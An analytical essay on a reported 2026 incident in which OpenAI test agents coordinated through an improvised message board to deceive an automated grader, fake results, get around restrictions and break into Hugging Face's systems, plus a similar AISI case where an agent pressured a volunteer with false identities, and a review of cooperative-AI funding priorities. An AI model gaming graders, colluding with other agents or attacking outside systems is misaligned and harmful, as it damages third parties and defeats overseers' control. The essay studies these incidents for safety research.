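In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

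OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, so some were probably impossible.

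The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They entered parts of the company's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

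OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had left notes for each other during training in May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages. The agents soon rebuilt the board by a different method (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

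### Why the agents helped each other

Many of the agents had a task they could not solve as intended, so a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they expected an automated grader to read their records and reject any answer obtained that way, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the answers.

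Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and used an AI model to sort the reasons for joining that the agents gave in their written reasoning. The table shows six of the seven categories. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
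| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents could therefore expect some benefit to their own task. But some took risks that made sense only for the group. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce that to zero while raising the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain 3. An agent maximizing the group's total should therefore run the experiment, even though it would lower the agent's own expected score.

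Several agents accepted risks of this kind. One agreed to end its run early for an experiment, although it had a very large budget left. It expected the grader to fail it anyway and reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another agent cancelled its experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the others. The agents still considered their own tasks when deciding how to help the group.

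Wijk and colleagues did not notice free-riding, although agents preferred projects that would also help with their own tasks. By contrast, some reasoning models contributed little in laboratory public-goods games. One possible reason for the difference is that Wijk and colleagues' agents were not competing for anything scarce, since one agent passing its test did not reduce the others' chances.

The group also developed a division of labour. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Two agents independently introduced personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, and the idea then spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. But coordination often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto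 a risky plan.

Nobody designed these conventions or trained this group to use them, which supports claim 2. Capable general-purpose models can apparently solve many coordination problems as they arise, at least when they are copies of the same model. But in this case, better coordination made the agents more dangerous. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to read most of the records, and they warn that its summaries may have exaggerated the agents' achievements.

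### A conflict between the group and its overseers

Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, because the agents cooperated where people did not want them to. The agents' interests clashed mainly with those of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue because its "task [was] impossible" and its peers were already taking part.

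A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join after recognising the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But in about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. About 7% of the records contained faked results, which the agents had produced while testing ways to deceive the grader.

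This is a hard case for claim 4, that the gravest multi-agent dangers come from agents whose interests differ. Resolving conflicts among these agents would not have protected Hugging Face, and might have made the attack more effective. A defender of the claim could reply that the underlying problem was misalignment, which a single agent can also have. As evidence, they could point out that on 8 May, before the first known note between agents, an agent working alone tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions to complete an apparently impossible task.

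That reply does not account for what the agents gained by working as a group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some experiments ended the run of the agent that carried them out, so only other agents could use the results. Still, the agents never found the general method they were seeking for deceiving the grader, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

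The scale of the harm is a better defence of claim 4. The attack was serious for Hugging Face but nowhere near an existential catastrophe, and it provides little evidence about whether collusion is a greater danger than other risks, such as a war between states that rely on AI. It does show that agents can cause harm together without any conflict among themselves.

### Whether team training was to blame

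*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), by a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports OpenAI's view that training models to work as subagents was an important reason the agents deferred to others. If this explanation is right, training agents to be good teammates can directly reduce safety.

OpenAI gives a narrower explanation in its technical report. It says that it trains its leading models to communicate through a special collaboration tool, and that they sometimes learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. OpenAI believes this habit came from training in which collaboration was useful. This would explain why agents talk to each other, but not why they would follow each other's orders. Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's suggestion that collaboration training could also explain why agents may have treated requests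 from others as instructions, but investigating this was outside the scope of their work.

Individual rewards could also have taught the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trained the main model involved while agents could already reach an unintended message board. If an agent finds another agent's answer there and scores higher on its own task, training makes it more likely to look for such messages again, even though the two agents share no reward. OpenAI confirms that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

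The collaboration training had a common payoff if the subagents learned from the orchestrator's final result. OpenAI had some details of the main model's training and use removed from the investigators' account to protect its intellectual property. During the attack itself, the agents had separate tasks and no designed team reward. The strongest criticism of team training is therefore that the agents carried habits learned in a team into a test where they were supposed to work alone.

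Other conditions mattered too. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that running agents with the software and instructions from its coding product could make them less than a hundredth as likely to break into infrastructure. Impossible tasks, long runs, rewarded cheating, missing safeguards and collaboration training were all present, and it is impossible to tell from a single incident how much each contributed.

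Anderson considers subagent training the less worrying explanation. The alternative is that models learn to recruit others as a general strategy for reaching difficult goals. A developer could change one kind of team training but would find it harder to remove a strategy that helps with almost any task.

### A similar case at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test in late July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

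Cooperation was a smaller part of this incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, the agents were supposed to work independently.

The case suggests that unsanctioned cooperation is not limited to one company's models. But Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, so the case does not show which of the possible causes is responsible.

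The two incidents also do not show how common such behaviour is in general. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, but it had allowed internet access, turned off some safeguards and in some runs misconfigured the task. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. At OpenAI, the 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of those it had started, but the proportion would probably have been different with solvable tasks or without a shared service. Both organisations discovered the behaviour through general security alerts rather than a system built to detect cooperation between agents, so quieter cases could go unnoticed. Incident reports also leave out the many runs in which agents behave properly.

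### The hazards of different rewards

Anderson expects AI companies to train more agents together and argues that each way of rewarding them has its own hazards. Fully cooperative training may make agents too willing to abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. It may also encourage them to write compressed messages that people cannot easily read, because shorter messages save time and computation. The attack on Hugging Face makes it plausible that agents would defer too readily to a group, although other kinds of training could have produced the same behaviour.

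Companies could instead reward each agent for its contribution. Suppose two agents write a report that earns 10 points, and a grader gives 6 to the first and 4 to the second. If the first agent convinces the grader that it came up with the second's best idea, it might get 8, although the report is no better. Anderson warns that such rewards encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and may lead agents to hide their work so others can't take credit for it.

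This hazard depends on how the trainer measures contributions. If it uses a counterfactual comparison like COMA's and the estimate is accurate, an agent can improve its score only by improving the team's result. A grader that assigns credit from the agents' own accounts is much easier to exploit. Anderson gives no example of a deployed system in which contribution-based training has caused this problem, so it remains a prediction.

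Competitive training could reward agents for exploiting others or gaining power over them. Anderson's evidence comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either. This is better evidence about the effects of training than either hacking incident, because the developer changed the training and saw a different result. It does not show which of the two was responsible.

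Anderson suggests that an agent trained to ignore pressure from other agents may also become less willing to accept correction from people. Adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour may not help if that behaviour still earns a high reward, because the agents could learn to hide it.

None of this shows that individual or competitive rewards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack already had separate tasks, and each could gain from a method of cheating that worked for everyone. To measure the effect of team training, a developer could train copies of one model with different rewards, then give them the same impossible tasks and a way to exchange messages inside a secure simulation. The developer could then compare how often they cooperated against instructions.

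## How researchers and funders have judged the area

Experiments on team training can show what makes agents cooperate against instructions, but they can't settle whether a war between states that rely on AI is a graver danger than a group of machines that escapes human control, because neither has happened. Researchers and funders still have to compare such dangers when choosing what to work on or fund, and several have published their judgements. How much these judgements support claim 4, that the gravest multi-agent dangers come from agents whose interests differ, depends on the reasons behind them and on whether the researchers and funders reached them independently.

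### Critch's marks for ten areas

In 2020, Critch gave marks out of ten to ten areas of AI research and called the marks "entirely subjective". The table orders the areas by how much Critch thinks they help existential safety. A high mark for neglect means few people work on the area relative to its value.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
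| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
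| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Critch thinks technical research helps existential safety mainly by preparing for rules that society will later want to impose on AI. If a method for meeting a rule already exists, or is one year away instead of ten, companies find it harder to argue that nobody could comply. Interpretability research, which helps people understand how a system reaches its decisions, fits this pattern. So does computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions.

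MARL gets a score of only 2 because Critch expects its main use to be helping companies deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines that might endanger society. Critch sees the most promise in projects that try to get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent fights between fleets in which bystanders get hurt. But Critch fears that even this work could help machines cooperate without people, who might gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster.

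Critch attributes most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries to the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems and people's failure to anticipate it. MARL's low mark is for whether more research would help, not for its relevance to that risk, and Critch's reasons include possible harm as well as lack of benefit. MARL scores higher on educational value, where it ties with interpretability, because researchers who train several agents see for themselves how hard it is to make them behave well.

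Critch did not rate common-payoff research separately. Critch is most interested in MARL in which agents train separately, compete and can communicate, because AI systems from different institutions will probably interact this way. QMIX, which trains agents centrally on a single reward, is nearly the opposite. Critch would probably have rated it no higher than the field as a whole, but that is an inference.

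The marks also depend on how one classifies the research. Critch treats MARL, which gets 2, as work that involves no people. Experiments in which an agent cooks with a person or plays Hanabi with one could equally count as human-robot interaction, which gets 6 because it makes researchers think about real people's wishes and weaknesses. Assistance games are closer to preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, which gets 1. Critch argues that progress in preference learning, and in alignment generally, brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves society less time to agree on treaties. All of this research can use the mathematics of a shared payoff, so a common-payoff project could get any of the three marks.

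### Replies from alignment researchers

One alignment researcher who summarised Critch's ratings for colleagues did not dispute the mark for MARL, but disagreed with Critch about which risks matter most. Critch relies on companies' existing incentives to produce systems that are robust and understand people's preferences, and expects governance to be the harder problem. The researcher was more optimistic about governance, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at about 10% if nobody did extra work for the sake of the long-term future. On this view, preference learning and assistance games deserve a much higher mark than 1, while an algorithm for teams of robots would be rated little higher.

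A second alignment researcher, replying to a later essay by Critch, agreed that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of how AI could lead to extinction. But the researcher expected reasonably well-aligned AI systems to coordinate much as people do, and so thought that helping existing people and institutions coordinate would usually be worth more than research on MARL or computational social choice.

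Critch answered that the problem for AI systems is different in kind, and that the reply might undervalue technical work, including MARL, that helps human institutions coordinate. Critch gave smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as an example of a technical idea that changed how people cooperate. Critch therefore still saw value in MARL with the right aim, despite having given it 2/10.

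Neither side had data on how AI systems coordinate, and the evidence since then is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves much as people might have. But in Anthropic's game experiment, most of the agents in one team independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A group of people would be unlikely to do this, so experience with human institutions would not prepare anyone for that kind of failure.

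### Too much conflict or too little

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), the founding paper of cooperative AI, mainly criticised machine learning for concentrating too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are easier to analyse than most. Critics of common-payoff research sometimes cite the paper, although such research was not its main target.

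To check this impression, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into conflicting interests, mixed motives and common interest. They then counted how often other fields cited each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10% to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

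From this they concluded that reinforcement learning researchers had neglected common-interest and mixed-motive games, and they called for more work on both. They welcomed a shift that had already begun towards Hanabi, Overcooked and team games, and they expected mixed-motive research to be critical.

The count relies on keywords, which Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge are a rough guide to what a paper studies, and on citations, which measure attention rather than value. The published percentages also don't show how the remaining citations divide between common-interest and mixed-motive work, so readers can't tell from them which was more neglected.

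In the master's thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (University College London, 2022), Baumann is less favourable to common-payoff research. Baumann accepts that games with a shared goal are a step towards cooperative agents, but calls them "a particularly easy case" that avoids much harder problems such as bargaining and mistrust.

Baumann also describes most work on MARL as fully cooperative. This is compatible with the complaint about too much conflict, because common-payoff work could still be the largest category if 10% to 15% of citations go to games of pure conflict. Baumann adds that most headline results came from two-player zero-sum games, so these games may have received more attention than their share of papers would suggest. The call for more mixed-motive research is older than either work. Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should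 look beyond problems of pure common interest.

The thesis includes some evidence that mixed-motive games are hard. Baumann added a planning agent that could pay or fine two learning agents to raise their total reward. With unlimited payments, such a planner could turn any game into a common-payoff game. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the planner learned to bring about cooperation. In a larger coin-collecting game, training took more than 100,000 episodes and cooperation was inconsistent. But Baumann didn't train the same agents with a shared reward from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how much easier that would have been.

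### From opinion to funding rules

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures, has made a similar judgement part of its policy. It selects work by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and defines neglectedness by whether the work is likely to happen anyway.

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives fully cooperative work a low impact rating in its guidance for the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which is open until 20 December 2026. It used the same words in its guidance for the previous fellowship and for the 2025 research grants. The rating lowers a project's chances but doesn't exclude it. However, the foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, which excludes most assistance games. This doesn't imply that assistance games are unimportant, because other funders support alignment.

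The fellowship's four criteria are impact, feasibility, neglectedness and the risk that the research contributes to more dangerous systems. A new algorithm for teams could therefore lose marks on impact for addressing the wrong kind of failure, on neglectedness because companies will pay for it, and on risk because it makes agents more capable.

In its introductory course, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that companies have financial reasons to build AI agents that think strategically and resist exploitation. An agent that haggles for a customer, for example, is little use if it always gives way. This is the foundation's reply to the objection that conflicts of interest would matter less if developers could choose what agents want, because they could simply make them friendly and cooperative. The foundation also notes that the boundary between shared-payoff and mixed-motive settings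 is not sharp, because agents with almost the same goals can behave as if they had mixed motives when each has different information.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call of June 2026 has the most detailed exclusions. The foundation issued the call, worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British government's research agency ARIA. The table pairs four rules from the foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* with invented projects that the rules would probably exclude.

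| What the call excludes | Example |
|---|---|
| Work mainly on capability, including general cooperative capability, without a clear safety motivation | A mixing network that wins more StarCraft battles than QMIX |
| Solutions that need one principal in control of all the agents | A monitor that works only if one company runs every agent |
| Training for cooperation that researchers test only on single agents or pairs | A Hanabi partner tested only in two-player games |
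| Toy systems with no credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents | Simple learning programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma |

Under the first rule, the call excludes any project whose main contribution is better performance on a task and whose safety analysis came later, however the applicants describe it. The last rule applies to mixed-motive research as much as to common-payoff research. It would also exclude a study of conflicting interests that consists of small matrix games, so the funders don't treat mixed motives as enough to make a project valuable.

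The call opened on 11 June 2026, and about a month later agents that all belonged to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. A monitor that relied on OpenAI's control over its own agents might have caught them early, but the rule about a single principal would put research on such a monitor out of scope. The funders can reasonably reply that OpenAI should pay for that research.

### Grants that look like exceptions

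The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance would be a poor indicator of its judgement if it had funded much common-payoff research anyway. The grant most likely to be an exception to that guidance is one of $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky of New York University for a project called "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams". According to the foundation, the project aims to build agents that learn a new partner's habits from a few interactions, by prioritising strategies that are simple to describe and therefore easier to learn.

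The project is mixed-motive research that uses ideas from work on teams. Its test is Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players with partly conflicting interests form coalitions, and it also checks whether other players can exploit the agent. The project resembles zero-shot coordination, but with a little practice allowed.

The same is true of a $134,175 grant for a contest in which agents met unfamiliar partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the scenarios as mixed-motive, with tests of bargaining and enforcement as well as coordination. A grant to Joseph Halpern of Cornell University is closer to the shared-payoff setting, because it concerns the shared intentions that agents need to pursue a joint objective. Even this project includes ways for agents to punish each other for unreliable signals.

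The Cooperative AI Foundation's summaries from December 2024 and July 2025 describe 17 grants in total, none for a project confined to agents with a shared payoff. Most of the projects began before the foundation's rules became strict. According to *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the foundation deliberately kept the scope broad in 2024 and made it much more precise for 2025. Its preference for mixed motives therefore seems to predate the detailed guidance, although researchers who study agents with a shared payoff may not have applied.

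The Cooperative AI Foundation has been more flexible about the people it supports. From 2021 to 2023 it helped Jakob Foerster set up a laboratory at Oxford and hire Christian Schroeder de Witt, who had led the study of independent PPO in StarCraft. Its 2025 PhD fellows include Hannah Erlebach, whose earlier projects include a method for improving teamwork with new partners in cooperative MARL (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). Its 14 fellows for 2026 include Shashank Reddy Chirra, lead author of the study in which coding agents wrote programs for Hanabi and OvercookedV2 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). Chirra's stated focus is now negotiation, debate and coordination under mixed incentives. These choices suggest that the foundation values common-payoff research as training for harder problems, a view similar to the one behind Critch's score of 6 for educational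 value.

Other funders are more open to research on teamwork itself. Schmidt Sciences, a partner in the June call, has a separate programme to build a platform on which agents with different training and abilities must collaborate under pressure. It hopes for "more effective teams" of agents that people can still understand. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has published a summary of a project on people and machines that share goals but must coordinate without central planning. The summary cites safety as a reason for the work, since failures to coordinate can injure people and damage property, though such harm is far from existential.

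The US Office of Naval Research has also partly funded research on zero-shot coordination, described in the University of Illinois' *Ad Hoc Teaming*, for uses such as search-and-rescue robots from different organisations. Common-payoff work can therefore find funding outside companies and safety charities, which strengthens the case that a small charity should spend its money elsewhere.

### Work that would happen anyway

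According to the argument from neglect, the value of a grant depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a better method for coordinating delivery robots would prevent 100 accidents a year, but a company would develop it three months later without the grant. The grant then prevents 25 accidents. A method for detecting when agents hide information from their operators might prevent only 20 accidents a year, but if nobody else would develop it for five years, a grant for it prevents 100.

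The Cooperative AI Foundation's June call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applies this reasoning through a criterion called philanthropic fit. Applicants have to show that a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This is hard to show for algorithms that make teams more effective, since firms such as Moonshot already train orchestrators for their products. Such commercial work is consistent with Critch's forecast that MARL would not be neglected at all by 2030.

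But a field can have many researchers while an important question within it gets little attention. A company has more reason to study why its agents duplicate each other's work than whether team training makes them follow each other in attacking outsiders. When OpenAI's staff first found the agents' message board, for example, nobody outside the company had yet been harmed, and the staff did not treat the board as a reason to stop the test.

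Critch recognises this difference, forecasting zero neglect for MARL but warning that the field probably won't become more "civic-minded" as it grows. Critch also expects heavy corporate investment in interpretability, but might become less keen on the area if all the work served commercial or military ends. Critch argues that the law deals more easily with harm when one party is responsible, so harm that several parties cause together gets too little legal attention. If so, companies may face little pressure to prevent the harms most typical of multi-agent systems.

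Companies do some of this work, including Anthropic's experiments with teams of Claude agents. But companies decide what to release. OpenAI, for example, kept some details of its main model's training out of the investigators' account.

The argument from neglect therefore counts strongly against funding another value-decomposition algorithm, but much less against studying how shared rewards affect agents' behaviour outside the team. The June call partly allows for this, since it excludes work on cooperative capability only when it has no clear safety motivation. The fellowship guidance, however, marks down work in the fully cooperative setting whatever question the researcher asks.

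The skills that help agents cooperate, such as predicting others and making credible commitments, also help them deceive and threaten. In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post for beginners, a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff accepts this but notes that others are developing these skills anyway, so researchers should concentrate on promoting the beneficial uses and suppressing the harmful ones. The foundation calls this differential progress. The same reasoning weakens the objection that common-payoff research speeds up dangerous capabilities.

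### How independent the judges are

Several of these judgements come from the same small group of people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors. The Cooperative AI Foundation has listed two of them, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, as trustees, and three more, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson, as advisers. Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor supervised Baumann's thesis. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, is lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the June call lists as one of its three inspirations. The paper, the thesis, the risk report and the funding rules all stress mixed motives, but because of these ties their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

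Funding also connects some of the people who judge the area. Jesse Clifton, a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, is a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, which funds the foundation. Foerster, an adviser to the foundation, has received a grant from it, and at least two of its 2026 fellows are Foerster's students. Such overlap is common in young fields, where few people know enough to review an application. The foundation allows advisers to apply for grants and relies on external reviewers to manage the conflict of interest.

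The group has no obvious motive to belittle common-payoff research, however. Leibo and Graepel co-wrote the VDN paper, and Foerster co-wrote QMIX. People who helped create the main methods for training teams now advise or govern a funder that rates such work lower. They know its strengths well, and a preference for their own past work would have led them to favour it. But they now have a stake in cooperative AI as a separate field, and its claim to be separate rests largely on mixed-motive problems.

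Critch is the most independent of these judges. Critch's ratings don't come from the foundation, and unlike the foundation, Critch sees danger even in the research on competing agents that it most wants to fund. Both agree that work on agents with different interests has more potential than work on teams. This agreement is better evidence for claim 4 than agreement within the foundation's circle, although the June call cites Critch's earlier research as an influence.

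None of the judges has published a calculation from evidence to a score. Critch formed the ratings over two years of writing a research agenda on existential safety, and gives reasons for each one but no range of uncertainty. A gap as large as that between 2 for MARL and 8 for interpretability probably reflects a firm opinion, but the gap between 2 and 3 may mean nothing. The foundation introduces its view of fully cooperative work with "We believe", and the guidance cites no study that compares the harm from different kinds of cooperation failure.

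The judgements are also older than much of the evidence. Critch wrote before language models could work as agents, when a typical team consisted of small networks trained for one game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's rule on fully cooperative work dates from 2025 at the latest, and its wording in the current fellowship guidance is the same as it was before the attack on Hugging Face. The foundation plans to update its research priorities in 2027.
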